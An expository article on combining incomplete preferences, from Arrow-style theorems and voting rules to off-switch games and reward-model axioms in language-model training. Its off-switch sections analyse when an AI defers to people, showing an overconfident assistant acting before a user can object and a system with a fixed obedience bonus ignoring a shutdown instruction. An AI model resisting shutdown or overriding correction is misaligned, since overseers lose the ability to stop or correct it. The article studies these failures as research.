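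A single option at the top meets the condition, so the theorem covers every rule that always ranks one option best. If the group's order can't contain gaps, a weak dictator is a full dictator. So a group that insists on a complete ranking can't avoid a dictator by letting people leave pairs unranked.

### How the proof works

The proof adapts a standard proof of Arrow's theorem. It finds a person who can single-handedly move an option from the bottom of the group's order to the top, and then shows that this person has a veto. The version here is for group orders whose bottom options are all tied:

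1. Suppose each person puts B either alone at the top or alone at the bottom. The group then can't put B in the middle. If it ranked A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, everyone could move C above A without changing how either compares with B. By independence, A would still be at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, so A would be at least as high as C. But unanimity requires C to be above A.
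2. Start with B at the bottom of everyone's order, then move it to the top for one person at a time. B begins at the bottom of the group's order and ends at the top. Since it can't stop in the middle, one person's change must take it all the way. She is the pivotal person.
3. Now let the pivotal person rank A above B and B above C. The others rank A and C however they like and leave B where it was when she made her change. The preferences between A and B match those just before her change, so the group ranks A above B. The preferences between B and C match those just after it, so the group cannot rank C level with B or above it. If the group ranked C level with A or above it, C would also be above B by transitivity. The group therefore can't contradict her preference for A over C.
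4. Repeat the argument with other options in B's place. The condition on the group's order guarantees that the same person is pivotal each time, so she is a weak dictator on every pair.

Gaps make a difference in step 4. If the group could leave options unranked at both the top and the bottom, different people might be pivotal for different options. Pini and colleagues cite a related theorem by John Weymark, in which people submit complete rankings and the group's order can have gaps anywhere. In that theorem, power belongs to an oligarchy, a set of people who can impose any ranking they all agree on.

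### What the Pareto rule costs

The Pareto rule satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator, because anyone can block anyone else's preference. It therefore escapes Arrow's original conclusion, but only by making everyone a weak dictator. Giving everyone a veto seems much less objectionable than giving one person a veto. Pini and colleagues note that a group could also apply the rule to some of its members and ignore the rest, which would give vetoes only to the chosen members.

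The drawback is that the rule leaves most disputed pairs unranked. If people rank two options independently and at random, five people will all agree one time in 16, and ten people one time in 512. Even if 95% of a large population prefer X to Y, a random sample of 50 people will be unanimous only about 8% of the time.

Real gaps make this worse. Person 4 doesn't object to ranking A above C, but because she can't compare them, her answer cancels the preferences of the four people who can. Indifference doesn't block a ranking under the Pareto rule, so a designer who uses that rule should keep "I don't mind" separate from "I can't compare these".

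### When the group needs only winners

Pini and colleagues prove that the problem remains even when a rule only has to pick winners, as when a group chooses an apartment and doesn't need to rank the ones it rejects. Their theorem is for partial orders without ties, and the rule may return several winners. The rule must meet two conditions. First, if the same option is everyone's only undominated option, it must be the only winner. Second, the rule must be monotonic, which means that a winner must remain one if nobody lowers it relative to any other option. If nobody lowers any of the winners relative to any other option, the set of winners must also stay the same.

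With at least two people and at least three options, any such rule has a weak dictator, here meaning someone who always has at least one of her undominated options among the winners. This time the result can have any shape. The same conclusion holds for any rule under which every option could be the sole winner and nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences.

A weak dictator in this sense isn't always bad. One rule that meets both requirements declares every person's undominated options to be winners, which makes everyone a weak dictator and leaves nobody out. But a long list of winners may not help the group choose. If person 3 ranks A first and persons 1, 2 and 5 rank B first, both options must be on the list, however many others also rank B first.

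### Majority voting with gaps

Majority voting can do better if people's preferences are similar enough. In the version by Pini and colleagues, the group ranks X above Y only if more than half of the whole group, including those who can't compare the two, prefers X. The earlier test for a certain Condorcet winner uses the same threshold, so it works whether the gaps are real or the system hasn't asked. In the five-person example, B passes because three people prefer it to A and all five prefer it to C.

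The rule can fail even when nobody disagrees. Suppose one person ranks the options A, B, C, another prefers A to B but can't compare C with either, and a third prefers B to C but can't compare A with either. Two of the three people prefer A to B, and two prefer B to C, but only one prefers A to C. The group therefore ranks A above B and B above C but leaves A and C unranked. This result isn't a partial order because it isn't transitive.

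Pini and colleagues give a condition that prevents this. Every set of three options must include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last, no matter how people's gaps are filled in. The condition holds in the five-person example because nobody could rank C first, and the majority result is B, A, C. It fails in the three-person example, where one way of filling in the gaps gives the rankings A, B, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. The gaps are filled in only to check the condition, and the votes still come from preferences people actually hold. Majority voting also works in some groups where each person ranks so few pairs that the group's result never contains a chain such as A above B above C.

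Counting only the people with a view on each pair leaves fewer pairs unranked, but it can create a cycle even when no two people have expressed a view on the same pair. If one person says only that she prefers A to B, another only B to C, and a third only C to A, each comparison wins by 1 to 0 and the group has no consistent order.

### Weighting people by how much they compare

The rules by Terzopoulou and Endriss avoid cycles by considering only permitted outcomes, such as complete rankings or single winners, and choosing the one that agrees best with people's comparisons. Let Rᵢ be the set of comparisons that person i reports, and let w be a function that gives each comparison a weight depending on how many she reports in total. An outcome O scores

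Σ w(|Rᵢ|) · |Rᵢ ∩ O|,

where |Rᵢ| is the number of comparisons she reports and |Rᵢ ∩ O| is the number that agree with the outcome. When the group needs a single winner, an option earns her weight each time she prefers it to another option. If everyone ranks everything, all weightings elect the Borda winner.

Two weightings are especially important. One counts every comparison equally, and the other divides a total weight of 1 evenly among a person's comparisons. In the five-person example, four people report three comparisons each, and person 4 reports one:

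| Option | Every comparison counts 1 | Each person's comparisons share a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.67 |
| B | 8 | 3.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Weighting every comparison equally can produce a different winner from weighting every person equally. Suppose two people prefer B to A and also answer nine unrelated comparisons each, while a third person prefers A to B and answers nothing else. If every comparison has equal weight, B beats A by 2 to 1. If each person has a total weight of 1, split equally among their answers, A beats B by 1 to 0.2.

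This result violates a principle that Terzopoulou and Endriss call restricted majoritarianism. Under this principle, if nobody compares A or B with any other option, the group should follow the majority on that pair. They prove that the only weighting that always does so counts every comparison equally.

But pacts can change the result under that weighting. Suppose one person prefers B to A, another prefers A to B, and a third reports only that she prefers C to D. A and B are tied. If the second and third people agree to submit both of their comparisons, A beats B by 2 to 1, although nobody has changed her mind. If each person's comparisons instead share a total weight of 1, the two copies of "A over B" count one half each, and the tie remains. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that this is the only weighting unaffected by pacts between people who report equal numbers of comparisons. Every weighting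 is affected by some pact, and none satisfies both principles.

The choice of weighting has large effects when people report very different numbers of comparisons. Someone who ranks 3 of 20 essays reports 3 comparisons, while someone who ranks all 20 reports 190. If each person has a total weight of 1, each of the first person's comparisons counts about 63 times as much as each of the second's. A person who cares only about options A and B would then gain influence on that pair by claiming that she can't compare anything else. In a value-learning system, the number of comparisons also depends on how many questions the system asked, which is unrelated to what each person can compare.

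Adding the comparisons that people's stated preferences imply can also change the result. Terzopoulou and Endriss, who don't require preferences to be transitive, give an example. One person ranks three options in the order A, B, C, and two others say only that they prefer A to B and C to A. If every comparison counts equally, the rankings A, B, C and C, A, B each agree with five comparisons and tie. If the system infers that the two others also prefer C to B, the ranking C, A, B agrees with seven and wins.

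The Borda stopping test remains useful if the gaps turn out to be real. Suppose the record includes inferred comparisons and each counts 1. Any option that is certain to win or tie in every completion then also has the highest score, or shares it, when the gaps count for nothing. The reason is that x's lead over a rival in the recorded comparisons is never smaller than in the completion that is worst for x:

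- If a person doesn't rank x above the rival, the worst completion gives x only the options she has already placed below it, while the rival gets at least the options already below it.
- If she does rank x above the rival, the worst completion gives x a lead of one point plus one for each option that must lie between them. Her recorded comparisons already give x at least that lead.

So a system that stopped asking questions because an option had won doesn't need to find out which gaps were real. It needs another rule only when the test fails and the people with gaps have nothing more to say.

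### Sets of utility functions

Counting comparisons ignores how much better one option is than another. A set of utility functions, as in Aumann's model, can represent this and still leave some options unranked. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed when expected utilities from such a set fully represent a person's preferences over gambles. Her preferences must be transitive and continuous, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not change which she prefers. If her preferences are also complete, a single function is enough.

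In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if each person and the group all have complete preferences that follow expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends this result to people and groups whose preferences have gaps. A set of utility functions, rather than a single one, represents each person's preferences, and a set of aggregation rules that are utilitarian in a generalised sense represents the group's. Requiring the group to respect unanimous preferences as well as unanimous indifference narrows the set of rules.

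For example, Jonas is choosing between apartment A, which is near his work, and apartment C, which has a garden. A is 6 points better when he judges by the commute, and C is 3 points better when he judges by the garden. Kim has a single utility function, on which A is 4 points better.

| Weight on Jonas | A's lead if the commute matters | A's lead if the garden matters | Group's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
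| Same as Kim's | 6 + 4 = 10 | −3 + 4 = 1 | A over C |
| Twice Kim's | 12 + 4 = 16 | −6 + 4 = −2 | None |

With equal weights, Kim's preference is strong enough to settle the choice under each of Jonas's standards. The Pareto rule would leave the pair unranked because it ignores the strength of preferences. But if the group considers both weightings reasonable, it has no preference between A and C, and asking Jonas and Kim which apartment they prefer won't show which weighting to use.

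This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that receive only rankings. Adding Jonas's points to Kim's requires a common scale, which their choices alone don't provide, and a decision about how much each person counts.

### Conflicts within one person

A person who judges options by several standards has much the same problem as a group. If Ines ranks apartments separately by rent, size and location, her standards take the place of voters, and Arrow's theorem applies to any rule she uses to combine the three rankings into one. A rule that always produces a complete ranking, respects unanimity and treats no standard as a dictator must violate independence, so Ines's choice between two apartments could depend on a third. Pini and colleagues cite work by Didier Dubois, Hélène Fargier and Patrice Perny, who study decisions with several criteria and find oligarchies of criteria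 under additional assumptions.

In *Toy model piece #1*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) proposed a way to turn one person's partial preferences into a utility function. He defines a partial preference as a comparison within a single mental model, with everything else held equal, such as "the more people smile, the better the world is". In what he calls the sensible case, these comparisons arrange possible worlds into separate chains. The person can rank any two worlds in the same chain, but not worlds from different chains. His method gives the worlds in each chain equally spaced utilities centred on zero.

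Suppose one chain ranks four worlds, P, Q, R and S, from worst to best, and another ranks three, X, Y and Z:

| Chain | Utilities from worst to best |
|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| X, Y, Z | −2, 0, 2 |

The utility function ranks S above Z, although the person never compared them. It also makes the steps from P to Q and from Y to Z equal. For more complicated orders, the method minimises the squared differences in utility between neighbouring worlds while respecting the order. If worlds form a cycle, it gives them all the same utility.

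One reader pointed out in the comments that the method would give the same average utility to a chain of worlds where everyone's needs are met and a chain where the person lives in extreme poverty. Armstrong replied that the person would need a third preference stating that extreme poverty is worse. Another reader split X into three almost identical worlds. The longer chain then has utilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so Z rises from 2 to 4 and overtakes S, although nothing important has changed. Armstrong answered that such tiny differences belong in a separate partial preference with a low weight. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on the person or the designer to supply information that the original order lacked.

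Armstrong later marked this version obsolete. *Toy model piece #4* (2019) defines utility differences only between worlds in the same chain and scales each chain separately. In *Toy model piece #5* (2019), he explains that adding the utilities from different partial preferences fails because two options can end up equal even though the person ranked one above the other in the only direct comparison between them.

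Suppose, for example, that a person prefers A to B, B to D and B to E, and each preference gives 1 to the better option and −1 to the worse. A scores 1 from its single comparison. B scores −1 against A and 1 each against D and E, so it ties with A because it appears in more comparisons. But if her preferences are transitive, she also prefers A to D and E, so A must be her favourite. The partial order identifies A as the favourite, while the utility function does not.

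The wider plan also includes preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be less biased. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the method sorts partial preferences by level and combines them from the top down. The result at each level changes how the method treats the levels below, so a person's own higher-level preferences could supply some of the missing weights. Those preferences may have gaps too, and the designer still has to choose how to combine the ones at the top level. The method still produces a single utility function, a representation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise. A set of utility functions would at least keep conflicts between values visible.

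### What a group can decide from partial orders

A group can always combine partial orders if it accepts a partial order as the result. The Pareto rule does this using only the preferences people have stated, and it treats everyone alike. A group that needs one winner or a complete ranking has to add something, such as a weight for each comparison, a common scale of utility or a willingness to let irrelevant options affect the outcome. Asking people more questions about which option they prefer won't provide these, so the group has to agree on them separately, preferably before anyone knows which option would benefit.

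A system could start with the Pareto rule and discard any option that everyone agrees is worse than another. It could then apply several defensible rules to the same record to see whether they lead to the same option. In the five-person example, B wins by majority vote and under both weightings, so the choice among these rules doesn't change the result, even though person 4's gaps are real. If the rules led to different options, the designer would decide the outcome by choosing a rule, and the system should show the group which rule leads to which option.

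## Acting when no option is settled

When no option has won, what the system should do depends on why the choice is still open. If someone has a view that the system hasn't heard and that could change the result, the system should ask. If the answer is unlikely to justify the effort of asking, the system can take the option with the lowest maximum regret and tell the group how large the loss could be. If people have answered and can't compare the options, the system has to choose among the undominated options or hand the choice back to the group.

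In the five-person example, the assistant could first ask person 5 to compare A and B. If it can't reach him before a deadline, it can adopt B and accept a possible loss of 2 points. If he replies that he can't compare them, it has to choose without his preference. To tell these cases apart, it can try different answers for the comparisons it hasn't asked about and leave blank the ones people can't make. If the undominated options are the same whichever answers it tries, asking more questions won't change them.

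### Choosing among undominated options

The most permissive rule allows any undominated option. Suppose Jonas, who judges apartments by the commute and the garden, can now also rent D, which has a fairly short commute and a small garden.

| Apartment | Commute | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 |

No apartment beats another on both standards, so all three are undominated. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a narrower rule, which allows only options that are best by at least one standard. It would allow A and C but exclude D, the compromise that many people in Jonas's position would want.

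The system could also pick at random, which stops the designer from favouring an option and gives each side of a divided group a chance. But a coin toss between A and C gives Jonas an average of 3 points for the commute and 1.5 for the garden, and D is better on both. If D scored only 2 and 1, it would still be undominated, but the coin toss would be better on average on both. So the system should compare the lottery with the other options before it randomises.

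Another rule, the philosopher Caspar Hare's prospectism, allows an option if at least one completion of the person's preferences ranks no other option higher. When outcomes are certain, this allows every undominated option, because each comes first in some completion. The rule is more demanding when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the leases for A and C are in separate envelopes, and a coin toss decided which went where. Jonas doesn't know the result, but he knows that the left envelope also contains €10. In every completion, each apartment is better with €10 than without, so the left envelope has the higher expected utility and prospectism requires him to take it.

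Yet Jonas knows that if he opened both envelopes, he would have no preference between them, because €10 isn't enough to settle his choice between A and C. He could conclude that he may take either. But taking the money seems right, since it gives him the same chance of each apartment and €10 more. Hare raised this problem in *Take the Sugar* (2010).

### How permissible choices can add up to a loss

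*Ensemble prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2017) describes the philosopher Martin Peterson's objection to prospectism. Suppose Jonas has a lease on A with €10 off the monthly rent. He can't choose between A and C, whether or not A has the discount.

1. Someone offers him C for the discounted A. Some completions rank C higher, so he may accept.
2. Someone offers him A at full price for C. Other completions rank A higher, so he may accept again.
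3. The landlord offers to restore the discount for a one-off fee of €5. Jonas prefers to pay.

He is back where he started, but €5 poorer. No single completion allows both of the first two swaps, because one that ranks C above the discounted A must also rank C above A at full price, but prospectism lets him use a different completion each time. Peterson concludes that a theory of rational choice can't permit a series of steps that someone knows will end in a sure loss.

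Kaivanto proposes choosing the option that comes first in the most completions. The discounted A must rank above the full-price A, so C can go above, between or below them. The discounted A comes first in two of these three rankings and C in one, so Jonas should refuse the first swap. But the result depends on how many versions of each apartment are on the list. If a third version of A has an even bigger discount, C comes first in only one of four rankings, though nothing about C has changed. If A and C each have one discounted version instead, the two discounted apartments tie. Kaivanto treats the choice as an inference about preferences the person has yet to discover, which suits a comparison the person hasn't been asked about better than a real gap in their preferences.

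Jonas can also avoid the loss without completing his preferences. In the comments on John Wentworth's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), an essay on whether incomplete preferences can last, the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Jonas may still swap the discounted A for C, but he must then refuse A at full price. He ends up with C, which he doesn't consider worse than what he started with. A system acting for him would have to remember which options he gave up as well as which comparisons he made. For the same reason, a system that randomises should toss the coin once and keep the result.

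Memory doesn't help if the better option comes later. Suppose Jonas has A at full price and could swap it for C, then swap C for the discounted A. If he refuses the first swap, he misses the discount. Thornley therefore proposes a broader rule, which he calls Caprice. An agent should not make a series of trades if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to at least one. If later offers are uncertain, the agent can treat its next step as a lottery over what it would do afterwards.

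### Keeping later options open

Thinking ahead also gives the system a reason to prefer choices it can reverse. An AI assistant that answers in general terms can still give the full answer later, but it can't take back a full answer. Jonas could rent A for a month before signing a longer lease. The short lease is worth paying extra for if living there might help him make up his mind. If he will never be able to compare A and C, he would be paying an extra €50 for a chance to switch that he may have no reason to use. Waiting can also remove options, since someone else may rent C in the meantime.

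### Whether agents will complete their own preferences

Wentworth argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to fill in the gaps because they can benefit from it. In his example, John and David share a pizza and each can veto a change of topping. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

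Suppose that on 40 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and that on 80 other evenings they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John agrees to give up his veto, and David agrees to give up his with probability one half. On average, 40 pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy and 40 from anchovy to pepperoni. They eat anchovy as often as before, but they have 40 more pepperoni pizzas and 40 fewer mushroom ones, and both of them prefer this outcome. A single agent with these two sets of preferences would have the same reason to commit to a more complete ranking.

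Thornley replies that this gain exists only for an agent that applies vetoes without looking ahead. An agent that follows the Caprice rule and knows which trades are coming will already accept anchovy to get pepperoni. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change. A designer or a training process could still look ahead on the agent's behalf, and Thornley accepts that this might complete its preferences. Designers could choose to keep the gaps in its preferences, though he is unsure whether training would make that difficult.

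Two further points remain unsettled. Wentworth objects that an agent that remembers its past choices fills in its preferences anyway, one decision at a time. Thornley agrees, but says the process might take a very long time or never finish. He also concedes that such an agent may be indifferent to completing its preferences and so have no reason to resist doing so. Another commenter points out that the bargain depends on trades that people can repeat or reverse. Two people competing for one place in a rescue boat can't balance a loss in one trade against a gain in the next.

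The argument therefore shows that an agent can benefit from filling gaps in its preferences, but not that every capable agent will do so. To keep a value-learning system from treating its own tie-breaks as Jonas's preferences, the designer can store the two separately.

### When handing the decision back is better than acting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game* to work out when a machine has reason to leave a decision to a person. The machine can take an action, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person can let it act or switch it off. Her utility is U if the machine acts and 0 if it doesn't. The machine's objective is to maximise her utility, but it is uncertain about U.

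Suppose an AI assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that answering a sensitive request in full is worth 4 points to the user, and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Answering immediately is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 point on average. If the assistant waits for the user to decide and she always decides correctly, she stops every harmful answer, and the average rises to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points. If she decides wrongly 10% of the time, the average is 2.34 points.

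| Assistant's confidence that the answer is good | Act now | Defer, she never errs | Defer, she errs 10% of the time | Deferring is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.34 | 39% |
| 95% | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.39 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.56 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 | never better |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because her decision gives the machine information about U. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring could not beat the better of acting and switching off.

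They also consider a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. A correction means she overrides the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and her decisions follow the action's real value. The second is the loss her corrections would cause if they were unrelated to that value. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

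In their calculations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. Benavoli and colleagues object that it unrealistically models an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise her own utility.

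### When the person and the machine know different things

In the off-switch game, the person knows how good the action is for her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), show that a machine may have reason to act without asking a person, even a perfectly rational one, if each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

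| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only if she has version 2.0, which is worth 1 point on average. The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 immediately and asks only about code for version 2.0. When asked, the user then knows the code is for version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75 points.

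But if the assistant could tell her which code it had written, it could always defer. She would approve only compatible code, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. When the machine can share everything it has observed, the person can safely make the decision alone. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or letting the machine communicate only a limited amount, can make the machine defer less often.

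### Deferring to people whose judgement is limited

Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch game by having the machine learn the person's utility from her comparisons. The machine proposes a new option to replace the current one, and can make the change, keep the current option, or let her decide. Her rationality is bounded, so she may choose the worse option when the two have similar utilities.

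| | Machine certain of her utility | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person always picks the better option | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal in some cases |

When people make mistakes, a machine must therefore track its uncertainty explicitly if it is to defer to them, but tracking it doesn't guarantee deference. The same holds if the person can say that two options are too close to tell apart. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a machine that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Machines that also tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases, even when they calculated it only approximately. If each message carries a penalty, a machine that is certain never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes, so Benavoli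 and colleagues advise against penalising communication.

The game has to change when a person has several utility functions. If she is forced to choose between options she can't compare, she looks error-prone, so a machine that is certain of her utility would never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues instead give each action a vector of payoffs, one for each utility function, and let the machine rule out an action only if another dominates it. If the person is rational, deferring is then never dominated, whether or not the machine is uncertain.

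This guarantee doesn't require the machine to defer. Suppose Jonas lives in A and the machine could move him to C. Moving him has payoffs of 0 for the commute and 3 for the garden. If the machine defers, he stays in A because C isn't better on both standards, and the payoffs are 6 and 0. Neither action dominates the other, so dominance alone doesn't stop the machine from moving him without asking. In the paper, the machine takes no action when its options are incomparable. A designer could instead have the person decide in such cases. The machine should then record what Jonas chose without treating it as a preference.

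### When a system wrongly thinks it knows enough

A system that overestimates what it has learned stops asking questions too early and may also lose its reason to accept correction. Suppose the AI assistant assigns a 99% probability to a full answer being good, when its evidence supports only 70%. It also takes into account that the user errs 10% of the time. At 99%, acting is worth 3.90 and deferring 3.56, so the assistant acts. At 70%, acting is worth 1 and deferring 2.34, so deferring is better. The user's objection could have revealed the mistake, but the assistant acts before she can object.

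The stopping test can produce the same overconfidence, since one mistaken answer can make an option look certain to win. An assistant that takes this result as certainty about what the group wants will treat any later objection as an error. The designer should therefore let a necessary winner end the questioning, but people should still be able to stop or reverse the decision. The system's confidence should also account for the chance that the answers, the list of options or the model of the person is wrong.

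Benavoli and colleagues propose that a system should obey an instruction to shut down regardless of its confidence. They first consider a fixed bonus for obeying. If the bonus is 25 points and each task is worth 10, a system with three tasks left gains more by ignoring the instruction. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks at which this happens. They therefore recommend a lexicographic order, which compares actions first by whether they obey the instruction, and by usefulness only if they tie. This works best for a clear command. A rule against killing people, given the same priority, might forbid all driving, since any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They leave open how to build such an order into a real system.

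## Applying the test to language-model training

Developers who train a language model usually lack the short list of options and the several answers per person that the earlier examples had. The model can write an almost unlimited number of responses to a prompt, and annotators, the people who compare responses, each see only a few pairs. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) points out that datasets typically don't record who gave which answer. A developer may therefore have one yes-or-no answer per person and be unable to tell whether two answers came from the same person. According to a June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, a reward model has to generalize from these answers to responses nobody compared, prompts outside the dataset, and people nobody asked.

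### Why no response is certain to win

Suppose annotators compare m responses to a single prompt. As before, a response is certain to be the Condorcet winner only if more than half of the annotators are known to prefer it to each rival. An annotator who answers k questions can show that they prefer it to at most k rivals, even when transitivity is used to infer further preferences. The average annotator therefore has to answer more than (m − 1)/2 questions. With 100 responses, that means at least 50 questions each, and 50 is enough only if nearly every answer favours the eventual winner. If each annotator answers only one question, no response can pass the test when there are three or more to compare.

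The Borda rule needs nearly as much. An annotator who picks response X over a rival guarantees X a lead of at least one point over that rival, but any other annotator could give the rival a lead of m − 2 points or more. With four responses, X is guaranteed at least a tie only if, for each of its three rivals, at least two thirds of the annotators have picked X over that rival. That takes an average of two answers per annotator, and each has given only one, so hiring more annotators to give one answer each doesn't help.

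### How a reward model fills the gaps

A reward model gives every response a score, so it ranks every pair, including those nobody compared. Suppose it scores responses by a weighted sum of length and politeness, and training includes a small penalty on large weights. The only comparison in the data favours a response that is 2 units longer and 1 unit more polite. The fitted model then gives length twice the weight of politeness, and it ranks all other pairs by those weights.

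The scores would look much the same after a million comparisons, so they don't show whether the data were sufficient. Developers can check the model's predictions on comparisons they set aside, but this measures its average accuracy on similar pairs, not which rankings would change under other weights that fit the data equally well. To look for those rankings, a developer could train several reward models that fit about equally well and see where they disagree, which resembles looking for possible winners.

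The next stage of training can magnify a ranking that the data barely support. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised case, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours high reward. With β = 50, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the odds of the better-scored one relative to the other by e⁵, or about 148.

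The rewards also depend on which responses the developer included. Because standard training ranks responses by their Borda scores, a response does well if people prefer it to a typical alternative. If nine out of ten alternatives are rewordings of the same refusal, its score mostly reflects how it compares with that refusal. The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, though the designer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

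### When the fit overrules everyone

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested reward fitting against two requirements from voting theory in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. One is unanimity, which Arrow's theorem also uses and which they call Pareto optimality. The other is pairwise majority consistency, which means that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking the reward model can produce, it should produce that ranking. They prove that linear reward models, which add up weighted features, can violate both requirements when developers fit them with the Bradley–Terry model or most similar methods.

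In a version of their example with specific numbers, three people rank six responses that differ in how detailed and how cautious they are. Two of the people value detail and give caution three times as much weight. The third cares only about having less detail.

| Response | Detail | Caution | Score for the first two people | Score for the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 |
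| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

All three people prefer C′ to C. But if a developer fits a linear Bradley–Terry reward to all their comparisons, the weights come out at about 0.42 for detail and 0.085 for caution. C′ then gets a reward of −0.04 and C gets 0, so the reward model prefers the response that everyone likes less. (The published proof gives the first group equal weights on both features, which would make them prefer C. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect value that can be corrected.)

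*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why this happens. When people disagree about a pair, a large gap in either direction is penalized, so disagreement limits how large the weights can be. Within that limit, the fit reduces the total penalty most by favoring common comparisons and pairs that differ a lot. C and C′ are so similar that getting them wrong adds very little to the penalty.

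This failure happens because all the responses share the same few weights. If each response could have its own reward, the fit would follow the Borda scores, which rank one response above another whenever every voter prefers it. A more flexible formula doesn't remove the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy build a failing case with three voters for polynomials of any fixed degree d, using d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for small neural networks of any fixed width. These results don't show how often large reward models make such mistakes. The proofs also don't cover training the features along with the weights, which developers often do.

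There are several possible remedies, each with a limitation:

- Ge and colleagues give a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top in order of Copeland score, skipping any response that would break unanimity or that a linear reward could not put there. They also prove that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it looks only at which response the majority prefers in each pair, so reducing votes to majority verdicts doesn't solve the problem.
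- Hollender and Kraiczy restore unanimity for linear rewards by changing the data, so that comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the paired responses all differ by the same amount. Majority consistency can still fail.
- Nasipuri and colleagues allow each response a small adjustment to its reward. The adjustments can't help with responses outside the data, so they also train the shared weights to make fewer mistakes alone. On one dataset of real preferences, this reduced violations of the two requirements by 16% compared with a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

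Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of annotators rarely agree completely. They consider the requirement more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and an AI model judges each pair of responses by each principle. A unanimous preference is still the safest conclusion a system can draw from its records, because no missing answer can change it. A developer could therefore list the unanimous pairs and check that the reward model ranks them correctly.

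### How answers can carry over to unseen responses

Shared features also help because an answer about one pair of responses can reveal a preference about another. Ge and colleagues (2024) call this setting linear social choice. Each person has a weight for each feature and ranks responses by the weighted sum.

Suppose someone prefers the more detailed of two equally cautious responses, and the more cautious of two equally detailed ones. Her weights on detail and caution must both be positive, so she prefers any response that has more of both features to one that has less, including responses nobody has written yet. In general, a preference follows from her answers if the difference between the two responses is a sum of positive multiples of differences she has already judged.

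The stopping test also works here and, as in the spatial model, each person has far fewer possible rankings. With two features, a weighted sum can rank ten responses in at most 90 ways, so the system can check every ranking that fits a person's answers. Checking them all becomes impractical with the hundreds or thousands of features that language models use to represent text. The certificate also depends on the weighted sum describing the person's preferences correctly. If the person likes detail only up to a point, the system will draw false conclusions about very long responses.

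### What one or two answers per person reveal

With so few answers, a developer can try to learn how weights are distributed in the population instead of learning each person's weights. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* takes this approach. It assumes that the developer can keep drawing new people at random and can produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction, such as more detail with slightly less caution.

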